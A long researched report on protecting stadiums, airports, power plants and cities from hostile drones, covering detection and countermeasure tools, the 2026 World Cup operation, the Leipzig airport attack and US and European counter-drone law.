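Public tests of this quality are still rare. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, tested 17 countermeasures with the Norwegian police at Oslo's main airport in September 2021 because there was too little information about how such systems perform in real conditions (INTERPOL, 2022). The exercise lasted three days, while airliners kept taking off and landing. Brooks had complained two years earlier that most manufacturers had not tested their products at night or without advance notice, or measured their false-alarm rates.

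### Stopping a drone through its signals

Finding the pilot, as agents did in Atlanta, is still the usual way to stop a drone. Autonomy Global's *FIFA's World Cup Will Be America's Biggest Counter‑UAS Stress Test* reports that the FBI detected more than 1,400 illegal drones at major events in recent years and used technical countermeasures against only about 175 of them. DHS warns officers that their approach may prompt a malicious pilot to speed up an attack.

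Protocol takeover is the gentlest technical method. The defender's equipment imitates the pilot's controller, cuts off the real pilot and lands the drone in a safe place. The Sentrycs system at the World Cup worked this way. DroneDJ's *How police quietly took control of rogue World Cup drones* (2026) reports that more than 20 public safety agencies deployed a competing takeover product there, which suggests the method is popular but doesn't show how often it succeeded. Takeover requires a drone with a radio link and a control protocol that the equipment can imitate. If the takeover only partly works, the drone may hover, land at once or crash.

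A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies so that the pilot's commands can't get through. Broadband jammers cover whole bands, including those that Wi-Fi uses and some emergency services still depend on. Targeted jammers follow the drone as it hops between channels, which requires timing accurate to within milliseconds but disturbs fewer other users. Police in Kansas City had hand-held jammers called "drone guns" for the World Cup, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). US law restricts who may use jammers.

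Defenders cannot control where a jammed drone comes down, and jamming can also hamper the defence. DHS warned in May 2026 that counter-drone systems from different agencies could interfere with each other and leave gaps in coverage. CSIS adds that one agency's jammer might disrupt the radios of another agency's rescue crews.

Defenders can also jam a drone's satellite navigation, leaving it without a position, or spoof it, giving it a false one. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a drone may accept a stronger imitation as genuine (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*). The side effects can be serious because aeroplanes, ambulances and phones use the same signals. The FAA's *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* includes guidance on interference with navigation equipment. Brooks notes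 that satellite countermeasures do not immediately stop a fixed-wing drone. They can work on a drone that has no pilot, but not on a silent drone.

### Fibre-optic drones

The fibre-optic drones that Mullin mentioned to Congress have proved immune to jamming. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel along the cable as pulses of light, so radio receivers cannot detect the link either. Forecast International's *Safeguarding the World Cup* (2026) also describes jamming and takeover as ineffective "if there is no signal to disrupt", and recommends several overlapping kinds of defence.

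These drones need no advanced AI, so the lack of a radio link is already a problem. Each still has a pilot at the other end of its cable, whom police could try to find. An autonomous drone may have nobody nearby, but it has to navigate and recognise its target by computer, which creates other weaknesses.

Brooks told a security audience in 2019 that "RF mitigation methods are sunsetting", meaning that countermeasures against radio links were becoming obsolete. At the time, nearly all commercial counter-drone products were designed for use against drones that people flew by hand over the usual radio bands. Takeover systems and jammers were still prominent at the World Cup seven years later. The warning was premature for hobbyists' drones, which still use radio, but the war in Ukraine has shown it was right for drones built to attack.

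### Stopping a drone by force

A net gun fires a net that tangles the drone's rotors. DHS says such guns reach no more than 300 metres, and the drone may fall with the net around it. An interceptor drone can carry a net much further. The company Fortem supplied the World Cup's tethered-net system. It was the exclusive supplier of kinetic defences to all 11 American host cities, according to the trade publication i-HLS. Neither i-HLS nor CSIS gives a success rate against fast drones. In 2019 Brooks listed high speed as a weakness of nets carried by drones, and said their ability to work autonomously was still developing.

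Other interceptors simply ram the target. This is mechanically simpler but leaves two damaged drones in the air above whoever is below.

Most of these systems were also designed to stop one drone at a time. *A Modular and Scalable System Architecture for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (Pommeranz, Heynicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of defending drones that can fly in formation and share camera data. The team, at a university in Hamburg, has tested the system in simulation and in real flights, but the paper reports no attempt to catch a hostile drone, so it is an early step towards a defence against many drones at once.

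Guns and missiles have the longest record of military use. They don't depend on the drone's electronics, but missed shots fall back to the ground and hits scatter debris. C.Q. Brown, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said before the World Cup that American forces had learned to shoot down drones "where you don't have major population centers". At a stadium, CSIS writes, "there is nowhere to push the intercept away from people".

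A laser heats part of the drone until something fails. It has to stay on the target, and rain or cloud weakens the beam. High-power microwaves, the pulse weapons in Choussat's essay, may also damage other electronics nearby. Lasers and microwaves don't send bullets falling to the ground, though the drone still falls. Shaan Shaikh, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that these weapons may be preferable against large numbers of small drones because each shot costs less.

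There is little evidence about how these weapons perform over civilians. The Cipher Brief describes two rounds of DHS field tests a few years ago, one of kinetic defences and one of electronic defences that included trials against dark drones. When the article appeared, DHS was still reviewing the results and had not yet assessed the risk to bystanders.

The table lists all of these tools. The numerical distances come from DHS, and most of the descriptions of range in words follow Brooks.

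| Tool | What it needs | Reach | False alarms, or risk to people nearby | Works against a silent drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver | A radio link, preferably a known one | 4.5 km in a DHS test, much less near crowds | Confusion with other transmitters | No |
| Remote ID receiver | A drone that broadcasts its identity | Varies with the drone and surroundings | Few false alarms, but misses drones that do not broadcast | No |
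| Radar | A clear line of sight | 1.2 to 4.9 km in DHS tests | Birds and rain | Yes |
| Camera | Another sensor to point it | Depends on the lens | Birds and aircraft | Yes |
| Microphone | Fairly quiet surroundings | Short | Wind and other noise | Yes, at close range |
| Protocol takeover | A radio link it can imitate | Varies widely | Low if the drone lands where intended | No |
| Jamming | A radio link | Varies widely | Lost communications, and a drone that may come down anywhere | No |
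| Satellite jamming or spoofing | A drone that navigates by satellite | Long | Misled aircraft and phones, and a drone off course | No |
| Net gun | A good track and a close target | Up to 300 m | A falling drone and net | Yes, if defenders can track it |
| Interceptor with tethered net | A good track and a drone it can catch | Short to medium | Low if the tether holds | Yes, if defenders can track it |
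| Ramming interceptor | A good track and enough speed | Varies with the interceptor | Two falling drones | Yes, if defenders can track it |
| Guns and missiles | A clear line of fire | Short for guns, longer for missiles | Missed shots and debris | Yes, if defenders can track it |
| Laser | Clear air and a steady aim | Short to medium | A falling drone and a stray beam | Yes, if defenders can track it |
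| High-power microwave | A drone within range of the pulse | Short to medium | Falling drones and damaged electronics | Yes, if defenders can track it |

Tracking matters so much because every physical defence fails if the radar or camera loses the drone, as the last column of the table shows. The five sensors and three signal-based countermeasures can fail independently. The tethered net is the only tool in the table that works on a radio-silent drone and is also meant to keep it from falling on people, but it has not been publicly shown to work against a determined attacker.

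### Misleading a drone's camera

An autonomous drone may not respond to radio signals, but it still has to sense its surroundings, usually with a camera. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, showed that a printed pattern can deceive some of these cameras. They tested it on drones that follow a person automatically, as many consumer models can.

Drones that follow a person by camera keep their distance by tracking the person's size in the image. The tracking software draws a box around the person. If the box shrinks, which normally means the person is moving away, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size. Researchers have printed umbrellas with patterns that make the software draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches even if the person is standing still.

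The geometry gives a simple formula for where the drone should stop:

new distance = λ × r × starting distance

Here λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is how far the pattern shrinks the box relative to the umbrella. If the umbrella and the person are about the same size and the pattern halves the box, a drone that started 12 metres away should approach to about 6 metres. Some patterns shrink the box further as the drone gets nearer, which can draw the drone all the way in.

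The first physical tests used four tracking programs whose workings the researchers knew completely. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the tracking box returned to its original size. The drone started from seven distances between six and 12 metres and, with all four programs, always ended within nine metres, close enough for a net gun. Some of the starting points were already within nine metres, so better evidence comes from the two patterns designed to work progressively, which brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial.

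Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within nine metres on six flights and within six metres on three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are very light drones that follow people at about two metres. The Neo crashed on six flights and the HoverAir on eight. The only umbrella pattern that worked on the commercial models was the one that looked most like a standing person.

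The tests flew real products, which makes them more persuasive than a computer simulation. But ten flights per drone is a small sample, and the drones were only a few metres away and trying to keep their distance. Such tracking typically works up to about 20 metres. The researchers also measured the pattern's effect on recorded video and think it might work at 30 or 40 metres.

The bigger limitation for a power plant or a stadium is that FlyTrap's patterned umbrella draws drones closer. An attacking drone is already trying to reach its target, so this would help only if the pattern led it to a decoy or into a net. The umbrella also works only if the drone is targeting the person holding it. FlyTrap might one day protect an individual whom a drone is following, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it could protect a crowd.

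The FlyTrap method is evidence that autonomy brings new weaknesses as well as immunity to jamming. Older research had already found ways to make tracking software lose its target, which would be more useful to a defender than attracting the drone. Any such defence may be short-lived, because manufacturers can change their software. The Irvine team reported the flaw to DJI and HoverAir, and DJI confirmed that it had received the findings when contacted by Military.com for *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*. The same trick could also work against police drones, which use similar tracking.

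### How much time a defender has

Whatever tool a defender chooses, it has to work before the drone arrives. A simple sum gives the time available to use it:

time left to stop the drone = detection distance ÷ speed − time to identify and decide

A slow case is a consumer quadcopter at its top speed of 87 km/h, or about 24 metres a second. A fast case is an FPV drone at 160 km/h, or about 44 metres a second. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to identify the drone and decide what to do. This is reasonable for a well-prepared team, because FBI agents at the Super Bowl needed about that long to spot a suspected pilot, according to Autonomy Global.

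| Detection distance | Quadcopter: time to arrival | Quadcopter: time left | FPV drone: time to arrival | FPV drone: time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 km | 51 s | none, 9 s too late | 28 s | none, 32 s too late |
| 2.5 km | 103 s | 43 s | 56 s | none, 4 s too late |
| 4.9 km | 204 s | 144 s | 111 s | 51 s |

The first and last distances are the farthest at which the two radars in DHS's detailed results located a drone, and 2.5 km is the range that makers of several short-range radars claim. These assumptions are favourable, because a drone would typically be closer than that when detected, and the better radar took a median of 31 seconds to locate a drone already in view. In that time the quadcopter would fly about 750 metres and the FPV drone almost 1.4 km.

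Officials estimated the World Cup's decision window at about 90 seconds. A quadcopter at top speed covers 2.2 km in that time, so the estimate is consistent with detecting a camera drone a little over 2 km away. To have the same 90 seconds against an FPV drone, officials would need to detect it at 4 km, close to the limit of the better radar. Even then, they would have no time left to act if they used the whole window to decide.

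An FPV drone crosses the 300-metre reach of the longest-range net guns in under seven seconds, so defenders probably have time for only one shot. An interceptor drone can meet the target further out, but it has to take off and fly there first. At a stadium, defenders also want to stop the drone before it reaches the stands, so they have less time than the table shows.

Radio receivers would often improve these figures against an ordinary drone, because they usually locate it sooner and may identify the model. Against a radio-silent drone, the operator has to wait for a radar track and then for a camera picture clear enough to judge. The crowd makes detection harder even when there is a radio link. At 30 per cent of its best test range, the DHS radio receiver would detect a drone at about 1.4 km, a distance the quadcopter would cover in 56 seconds and the FPV drone in 30.

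Defenders can gain time by placing sensors further out or by deciding faster. Against an FPV drone, cutting 30 seconds from the decision gains as much time as detecting the drone 1.3 km further out. Agreeing in advance who decides, and what justifies using each tool, may be one of the cheapest improvements, but it is not enough if a fast drone is first detected at 1.2 km.

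## What protects stadiums, airports, power plants and cities today

For the 2026 World Cup, American officials set up what they called the most comprehensive drone defence in the country's history, and it covered each stadium for a few hours at a time. Most airports can detect some drones and halt flights, but very few can stop a drone. Power plants and substations depend mainly on flight bans, reporting rules and police investigations, and cities have almost no defences that operate every day. Nearly all the published experience involves hobbyists and unexplained sightings. The clearest exception outside a war zone is an attack on Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026, when a drone carrying explosives reached a parked aircraft unnoticed.

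### Stadiums

The usual protection for an American stadium is a flight ban. Lanier (2024), the NFL's chief of security, told a House hearing that the ban runs from an hour before a game until an hour after it, out to three nautical miles and up to 3,000 feet. It also covers major-league baseball, top-level college football and the biggest motor races. The ban lets prosecutors charge pilots who violate it, but it does not stop anyone who ignores it or doesn't know about it. The league counted about a dozen drones in restricted airspace during games in the 2017 season, 67 in 2018 and 2,845 in 2023. Better tracking explains part of that rise, though Lanier thought even the 2023 figure was an undercount.

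Stadium security staff had passive receivers to detect drones, and the NFL wanted Congress to let them use more advanced detection equipment. The league considered stopping drones a job for the police and did not ask for that power. In 2024 only federal teams could bring drones down. They had protected six NFL stadiums, each for a Super Bowl.

Those teams were scarce. By CSIS's count, the agencies met 77 of 121,000 requests for federal help since 2018. Hardee and Torphy (2025), from the Justice Department and the FBI, told senators that the bureau had run protection operations at 73 of more than 240,000 eligible events. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an eligible event is not the same as a request and CSIS also includes requests to DHS. In both, fewer than one in a thousand requests or eligible events got help. In Insurance Journal's *Increasing Drone Incidents Near Airports,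 Stadiums Prompt Alarm, Officials Say* (2025), a DHS official named Willoughby pointed out that the government covers the Super Bowl and asked, "What about the other 200-plus NFL games that are happening?"

#### The World Cup operation

During the World Cup, the United States tried to give that level of protection to many stadiums at once. It hosted 78 matches in 11 cities over 39 days. The FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions, according to the Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The closed airspace around each stadium was about the same size as for an NFL game. Smaller zones with a one-mile radius covered the fan festivals, and team hotels and training sites had their own restrictions. Pilots who broke the rules risked fines of up to $100,000.

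World Cup host cities bought radars, radio receivers and cameras to find drones, and Fortem's tethered nets and equipment that takes control of drones to stop them. Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard used similar systems for matches in Boston and San Francisco. Most of the money came from the federal government. Congress had approved $500 million for counter-drone work, and the first $250 million went to the host states and cities. That is about $3.2 million per match, although the equipment will outlast the tournament.

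The federal emergency agency, FEMA, awarded those grants 25 days after the application deadline, which is extremely fast for a federal programme but was still too slow for some host cities. The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* reports that Kansas City had everything running before its first match because it sent in its paperwork the day before a 76-day government shutdown. At least two other host cities struggled to get their equipment working in time.

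About 60 state and local officers, or five to six per host city, had passed the FBI's two-week course. They began the tournament as temporary federal officers because the rules for using their own new powers under the SAFER SKIES Act did not take effect until July 1, well into the tournament. The FBI led operations in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and branches of DHS led them in the other eight cities. "Ground intercept teams" of federal and local staff waited at each venue to go after drone pilots.

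By the end of the operation, the FBI had detected almost 1,600 illegal drones around the stadiums and seized more than 700, according to a news report that the House Homeland Security Committee quotes. No drone is known to have hurt anyone in a stadium. That is a good result for an operation put together in months, and the committee and the departments involved have presented it as proof that the approach works.

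#### Why the seizures say little about an attack

Kash Patel, the FBI director, said that the agencies "took down over 700 drones", but other officials in the same announcement called them seizures. A seizure can also mean taking a drone from its pilot on the ground, as agents did in Atlanta. The announcement gives no separate figure for drones that officers stopped in the air, but the FBI's earlier record suggests that these are a minority of the seizures. In the 73 operations before July 2025, the FBI found the pilot 377 times, more than twice as often as it tried technical countermeasures. Hardee and Torphy do not report how many of those attempts succeeded, but they describe a successful one at the 2024 Boston Marathon, where officers took control of a drone near the finish line and landed it so that bomb technicians could examine it.

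The totals also include almost 900 drones that the authorities detected but did not seize. Many probably left before agents arrived. That hardly matters when the pilot is a hobbyist who hurt no one, but a drone sent to attack a crowd would have reached it. Nobody knows how many drones the sensors missed.

Hobbyists' drones are also the easiest to catch, since they normally have a familiar radio link and a pilot nearby. The World Cup figures therefore mainly measure how quickly agents can find careless people. They provide almost no evidence about radio-silent drones, fast drones or several drones arriving together. The agencies have published no trial in which a team playing the attacker tried to get through.

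The operation provided better evidence about identification. In Kansas City, 17 agencies shared one live map that showed news crews' drones, police drones and Amazon deliveries as well as intruders. Officers there made 48 seizures by July 21. Ana Healander, whose company Airspace Link supplied the map, told The Drone Girl that "genuinely unauthorized, high-risk activity was a small slice of the total". Healander has a product to sell, but this remark does little to promote it and agrees with what CSIS found. Quickly ruling out harmless flights would also help against an attacker, because officers would have fewer unexplained drones to consider in the about 90 seconds they have to decide.

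During the tournament, on June 16, 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing five men of plotting to fly explosive-laden drones over a mixed martial arts event at the White House for the country's 250th anniversary. CSIS cites the case as a reminder that "volume is not danger", since one drone flown by an attacker matters more than hundreds flown carelessly. The charges have not been proven, and the alleged plot, like the earlier foiled ones, did not test any defences. Six days later, Axios wrote that the United States had not seen a drone attack like those in foreign wars.

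The next test will be protecting ordinary sporting events without a World Cup budget. The FBI expects to train 250 more officers to stop drones by the end of the next fiscal year, which would bring its three-year total to about 1,000, FedScoop reports. That would be far more than 60, but those officers will also have to cover prisons, airports, power plants and every other place the new law allows them to protect.

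### Airports

Airports still protect against reported drones mainly by stopping flights. The worst case remains London Gatwick in 2018, where a 33-hour closure disrupted 1,000 flights, according to Walker's testimony to a House committee (2025). Recent closures in Europe have been much shorter. Copenhagen's lasted about four hours in September 2025 and was the first in a run of similar incidents across the continent. Munich's closure the following month also lasted several hours and stranded many passengers.

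The closures continued through 2026. Berlin Brandenburg closed both its runways one evening in September after someone spotted a drone nearby. Meduza's *Drone sighting briefly closes Berlin Brandenburg Airport's runways* (2026) reports that controllers had recorded 28 drones there in the first half of the year, compared with eight in all of 2025, and had suspended flights seven times, so about three quarters of the sightings did not close the airport. A few days before the Berlin closure, Luxembourg had halted flights because of what the airport called "unauthorised" drones, according to Euronews' *Operations resume at Luxembourg airport after 'unauthorised' drones halt flights* (2026). At Cologne Bonn in late November, a single reported drone forced 15 passenger flights and 17 cargo flights to divert, according to Airways' *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*.

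Jersey, an island between England and France, had a particularly difficult weekend because it had so little anti-drone equipment. The first report of drones came at about 8.20 pm on Friday, October 30, and three incoming aircraft had to divert (Bailey, 2026, *Flights diverted after drone reports spark major operation near Jersey Airport*). Drones disrupted flights again the next night. The police learned of the drones from members of the public, and the airport could reopen only once they had gone. The Royal Air Force delivered specialist equipment on Sunday evening (Morel, 2026, *New specialist anti-drone equipment puts Island in 'safest possible position' going forward*).

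Jersey's police sent out 21 officers on the first night of the airport drone incidents and 16 on the second. Nearly four weeks later they were still investigating, and the government had decided to keep its review's findings secret on national security grounds, according to Channel 103's *Police resources deployed during airport drone incidents revealed*. Neighbouring Guernsey began reviewing its own plans.

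| Airport | Date | How long flights stopped | Did anyone recover a drone or catch a pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | September 2025 | About four hours | Not reported |
| Munich | October 2025 | Several hours | Not reported |
| Leipzig/Halle | August 5, 2026 | About two hours | Yes, an armed drone |
| Luxembourg | September 18–19, 2026 | Resumed by morning | Not reported |
| Berlin Brandenburg | September 23, 2026 | About an hour | Not reported |
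| Jersey | October 30–31, 2026 | Parts of two nights | No arrest reported by late November |
| Cologne Bonn | November 27, 2026 | About two and a half hours | Not reported |

The last column makes these closures hard to interpret. Hobbyists, saboteurs or lights mistaken for drones may have caused them. OSW's *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport* (2026), an analysis by a Polish think tank, says that German authorities usually cannot identify either the pilot or the motive. It reports 145 drone incidents at or near German airports in the first half of 2026 and 226 in all of 2025. The problem may be growing, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different organisations.

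#### The attack at Leipzig

On the night of August 4, 2026, an employee at Leipzig/Halle airport found a drone with an explosive device in the secure freight area, near a Ukrainian transport aircraft carrying ammunition. Police used a robot to make the device safe. Security-camera footage later showed that the drone had hit the aircraft's wing and fallen without exploding, according to *Russia Behind Drone Attack on Ukrainian An-124 at Leipzig Airport* (Greet, 2026).

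The German airport closed its runway, forcing a cargo plane that was about to land to pull up. A second flying object then appears to have struck the plane, which landed safely in Hannover with slight damage, according to Michigan Public's *Drone with explosives found at German airport* (2026). Closing a runway therefore does not remove the danger to aircraft already in the air. German media later reported that investigators had found a third drone and a suspected explosive in a field outside the airport. On September 1 the German government formally accused Russia of attempted sabotage and said a "low-level" Russian agent was responsible. Moscow denies the accusation.

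This case is the most informative in peacetime Europe because somebody was trying to destroy something. The defence failed at its first step, detecting the drone on its way in. The drone went unnoticed for at least several hours, so questions about who had the authority to stop it never arose. A fault in the device prevented an explosion. Gerald Wissel, who chairs a European association for unmanned aviation, said the drone had been "discovered rather by chance".

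Leipzig was arguably not a fair test of modern counter-drone equipment. It was one of eight large airports that the German government had chosen for new systems, and in early August installation was complete only at Frankfurt. Most other airports were also waiting for a completed system or were not on the list, so the gap was not limited to Leipzig.

The new systems may also do less than the word "defence" implies. In DW's *Can Germany defend itself against drone attacks?* (2026), Manuel Atug, of an independent German working group on critical infrastructure, calls them "more like detection systems" and says they had not intercepted a single drone. The Interior Ministry answers in the same article that the federal police have bought a considerable amount of equipment and that all eight airports should have mobile systems by the end of 2026. Joachim Lang, head of the German airports' association,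 made the same promise but warned that "absolute security is impossible", according to The Insider's *Eight German airports strengthen drone defenses*.

#### Who runs airport defences and who pays

In Germany, the federal police guard the large airports and operate the counter-drone equipment. After Leipzig, the government decided to expand the force's counter-drone unit from a planned 130 posts at four locations to 300 at eight. OSW puts the planned budget for equipment and staff at more than €100 million a year.

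It is still unclear who will pay for drone defence in the long run. The aviation industry has warned about the continuing costs, the trade site airliners.de reported in *Flugsicherung & Drohnen* (2026). *UAS detection and countermeasures*, from the German trade magazine Drones, says that disputes about responsibility and funding are still delaying practical solutions. One industry group quoted there wants airports and other operators to be allowed to act themselves or hire security companies. Operators would respond faster, but they would presumably also take on much of the bill and the risk of a mistake. Jersey borrowed equipment from the British armed forces, which was cheaper but much slower, and the company that runs its ports is now leading a review of what the island should have in future.

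American airports rely first on local police. In 2024 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that airport plans expected local officers to respond first to a drone, although only four federal departments had express authority to use counter-drone technology. Stadiums had the same mismatch between responsibility and authority. The new federal rule also covers airports, so trained local officers can now protect them, and AAAE (2026), which represents airport executives, has sent the government comments on how this should work. Walker told Congress that the FAA had recorded 411 illegal drone flights near American airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than a year earlier.

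### Power plants and substations

As recently as July 2025, American law made no permanent provision for defending power plants against drones. Hardee and Torphy told senators that federal teams could protect prisons and courthouses, but that the law left a gap for airports, power plants, oil refineries and chemical works. They asked Congress to at least let the owners of such sites use government-approved detection equipment, so they could spot intrusions and call for help. Trained local officers may now stop drones at critical infrastructure, but there are only a few of them and many thousands of sites, so most plants have nobody nearby who is equipped to do it.

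Nuclear plants have armed guards and thick walls, but they have no general duty to shoot down drones. In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, decided not to require defences against commercially available drones. It judged that attackers could not use them to cause a serious release of radiation or to steal nuclear material. This judgement concerned the drones that people could buy in 2019 and did not cover whether a plant could keep producing electricity after an attack. A later rule requires operators to report suspicious drone flights.

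Rules differ between European countries. The recent French and Polish laws allow certain operators or guards to stop drones but do not require them to own the equipment, so a company can comply and still have no defence.

Drones have made unexplained flights over nuclear sites for more than a decade. In the autumn of 2014, they flew over many of France's nuclear plants, and the authorities never established who was behind most of the flights. American nuclear sites had 57 drone incursions between 2015 and 2019. None of these flights is known to have damaged a reactor. They are weak evidence of hostile intent, but they indicate that flight bans alone don't keep drones out.

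Some people have targeted substations and clearly meant harm. The man arrested in Tennessee in 2024 is charged with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. Hardee and Torphy say he allegedly wanted to cut power to thousands of people and some hospitals, and prosecutors allege he hoped this would "shock the system" and provoke unrest. Investigators stopped him before he could carry out the plan.

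In an earlier case, in 2020, the drone did fly but crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without damaging the power supply. The FBI and two other federal bodies concluded in a 2021 bulletin that someone had probably modified it to attack the site, and called the incident the first known case of its kind in the United States. They had not identified the pilot. As at Leipzig, counter-drone equipment played no part in the attack's failure.

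Prisons, like power grid sites, are scattered and need watching all year. Between 2021 and 2024 the federal Bureau of Prisons installed drone detection at 64 of its 121 sites, which shows that permanent detection at many separate places is feasible. But a single agency owns all those prisons, federal law already covered them, and the agency could measure its problem with smugglers' drones. Reported incursions and sightings rose from 23 in 2018 to 479 in 2024. The power grid has many owners, and each would have to justify the expense of protecting against an attack that has probably never happened to it.

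Flight restrictions are cheaper and may become more common. In May 2025 the FAA announced a draft rule that would make them easier for fixed sites to obtain, according to the law firm Venable (2025). A restriction would help police at a power plant as it does at a stadium. Someone would still have to detect a drone, but its presence inside the boundary would be illegal, so officers would have less need to argue about whether it was allowed.

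### Cities

Cities get drone defences for big events and lose most of them afterwards. When people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones in late 2024, federal agencies had to send advanced detection equipment and trained observers to help local officials, as Daskal (2025) told senators.

Kansas City has gone further than most cities by keeping its monitoring system from the World Cup, which now helps to manage everyday flights by Amazon's delivery drones and the emergency services. Healander calls the system "infrastructure" and says the city never meant it to be temporary. This is a promising way to pay for permanent detection, because the system is useful to the city even if no one attacks. But it organises drones whose operators want to be seen, and does not stop one that arrives without warning. A map of legal flights helps against an attacker only if radar or cameras can find the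 drones that are missing from it.

Other American cities may follow, because FEMA's remaining counter-drone grants will be open to every state and territory.

In Germany, a joint centre in Berlin has been collecting drone reports around the clock since December 2025 from the federal and state police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. The centre can only share information about drones that somebody has detected, and Nico Lange, a security expert, told DW that the country lacks the sensor networks to spot every type of drone, especially slow ones flying low. Wissel's association wants real-time monitoring of all low-altitude airspace and a duty on every aircraft in it to broadcast its identity. A saboteur would ignore that duty, but the idea could still work if sensors could detect a drone that was not broadcasting, since the missing broadcast would mark it as suspicious.

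A permanent defence that also stopped drones would cause other problems. DroneXL (2026) reports that in 2025, Secret Service counter-drone equipment set off false air traffic alerts at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. The Secret Service protects particular people and buildings, and extending similar equipment across a whole city would make interference with aircraft, phones and emergency radios much more likely.

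Armies are not offering to protect civilian sites either. After Leipzig, some German politicians wanted soldiers to guard civilian airports. A Defence Ministry spokesperson replied that the armed forces already had tens of thousands of kilometres of their own fences to protect, and that promising to guard civilian infrastructure day and night "would proclaim a false sense of security".

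## Who may legally stop a drone

Since December 2025, trained police officers in the United States have been allowed to bring down dangerous drones, which they usually could not do before. A company that owns a power plant or stadium may not bring down a drone flying over it. Germany and Britain have been widening the powers of their police and armed forces to stop drones, and Ukraine lets some private companies, under military control, shoot at them.

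These changes make it possible to test whether a lack of legal authority is the main obstacle to civilian defence. If it is, protection should improve quickly once the law changes.

### Why stopping a drone was a crime

American law counts a drone as an aircraft, so a farmer who shoots down a trespassing one may break the same law as someone who sabotages an airliner. Other laws protect radio signals, computers and satellite navigation, including those a drone uses. In a joint advisory with three other agencies, the Department of Justice (2020) reviewed the criminal laws that using counter-drone equipment might break. The table lists the main ones and the ban on radio interference in section 333 of the Communications Act. The last column shows whether Congress has since exempted certified state and local officers from each law.

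| Law | What it forbids | Tools it affects | Lifted by Congress for certified officers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Sabotage Act | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Nets, guns, lasers, interceptor drones | Yes |
| Aircraft Piracy Act | Seizing control of an aircraft with "wrongful intent" | Protocol takeover | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Intercepting the content of a communication | Receivers that decode commands or video | Yes |
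| Pen/Trap Statute | Recording signalling data, such as a serial number | Most radio receivers | Yes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering or damaging a computer without permission | Protocol takeover, hacking | Yes |
| Satellite interference law | Obstructing a satellite transmission | Satellite jamming and spoofing | Yes |
| Communications Act, section 333 | Deliberately interfering with authorised radio signals | Jamming | No |

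The wiretap laws are the least obvious obstacle, because they can apply to a radio receiver that does nothing to the drone. Receiving a drone's video feed may count as intercepting the content of a communication, and the Justice Department warned that data passing between two machines can count as content too. Recording only the drone's serial number may still violate the Pen/Trap Statute. The Wiretap Act has an exception for signals that the public can readily receive, but court decisions have left the exception's scope uncertain, and the Pen/Trap Statute has no equivalent. Police can ask a court for permission during a criminal investigation, but a private company cannot get a Pen/Trap order.

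The Department of Justice also told buyers not to rely on a vendor's claim that a product is legal. Legality depends on what the equipment does with a signal, not on a label such as "passive."

Most of these laws barely apply to a radio-silent drone, because it has no signals to intercept or jam. Radar, cameras and microphones raise the fewest legal problems, although a radar may need a radio licence. But the law against damaging aircraft still applies to anyone who tries to bring the drone down by force.

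### How local police gained the power

Congress made the first broad exception for domestic law enforcement in 2018, when it let the Justice and Homeland Security departments detect, seize and destroy drones that threatened certain sites. The Defense and Energy departments had separate powers to protect their own sites. Everyone else remained subject to the criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026), the 2018 powers were meant to last four years. Congress has renewed them several times, and they now run until September 30, 2031.

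Until the SAFER SKIES Act became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill, a local officer who wanted to stop a drone had to join an FBI task force and act as a temporary federal officer. The Act lets state and local agencies act in their own name. Certified agencies may take steps "necessary to mitigate a credible threat" to people, buildings, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons, as quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026). These powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which regulates US radio use.

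The act also lets federal agents intervene when necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. Previously, they had to be protecting a designated site. Two existing police grant programmes can now pay for approved counter-drone equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

### What an officer has to do first

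The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued the detailed conditions as an interim rule, which took effect on July 1, 2026. They skipped the usual public comment beforehand, citing public safety and a 180-day deadline set by Congress. The text is in the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*.

An officer can qualify to detect drones and warn their pilots by taking a free online course. To stop a drone, an officer must complete the FBI's two-week course and hold an FAA remote pilot certificate. An officer with only the first qualification may not stop a drone even in an emergency, according to *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

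The equipment needs approval as well. One federal list names permitted types of technology, and a second names individual products that have passed a review by several agencies. Until the second list covers a type, officers may use any product of that type once they have taken the manufacturer's training. This lets police start sooner, but some may rely on equipment that no federal agency has finished evaluating. The FAA has seen "significant deviations" between what sellers of detection systems promise and how those systems perform in use, including how much radio interference they cause.

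The agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation that might involve stopping a drone. At least seven days before the operation, it must also submit a plan approved by a senior official and a lawyer. A power plant or prison can have a standing plan that lasts up to a year. This timetable suits a football match, or a plant that has prepared with its local police, but is much less useful to a town where a drone turns up unexpectedly.

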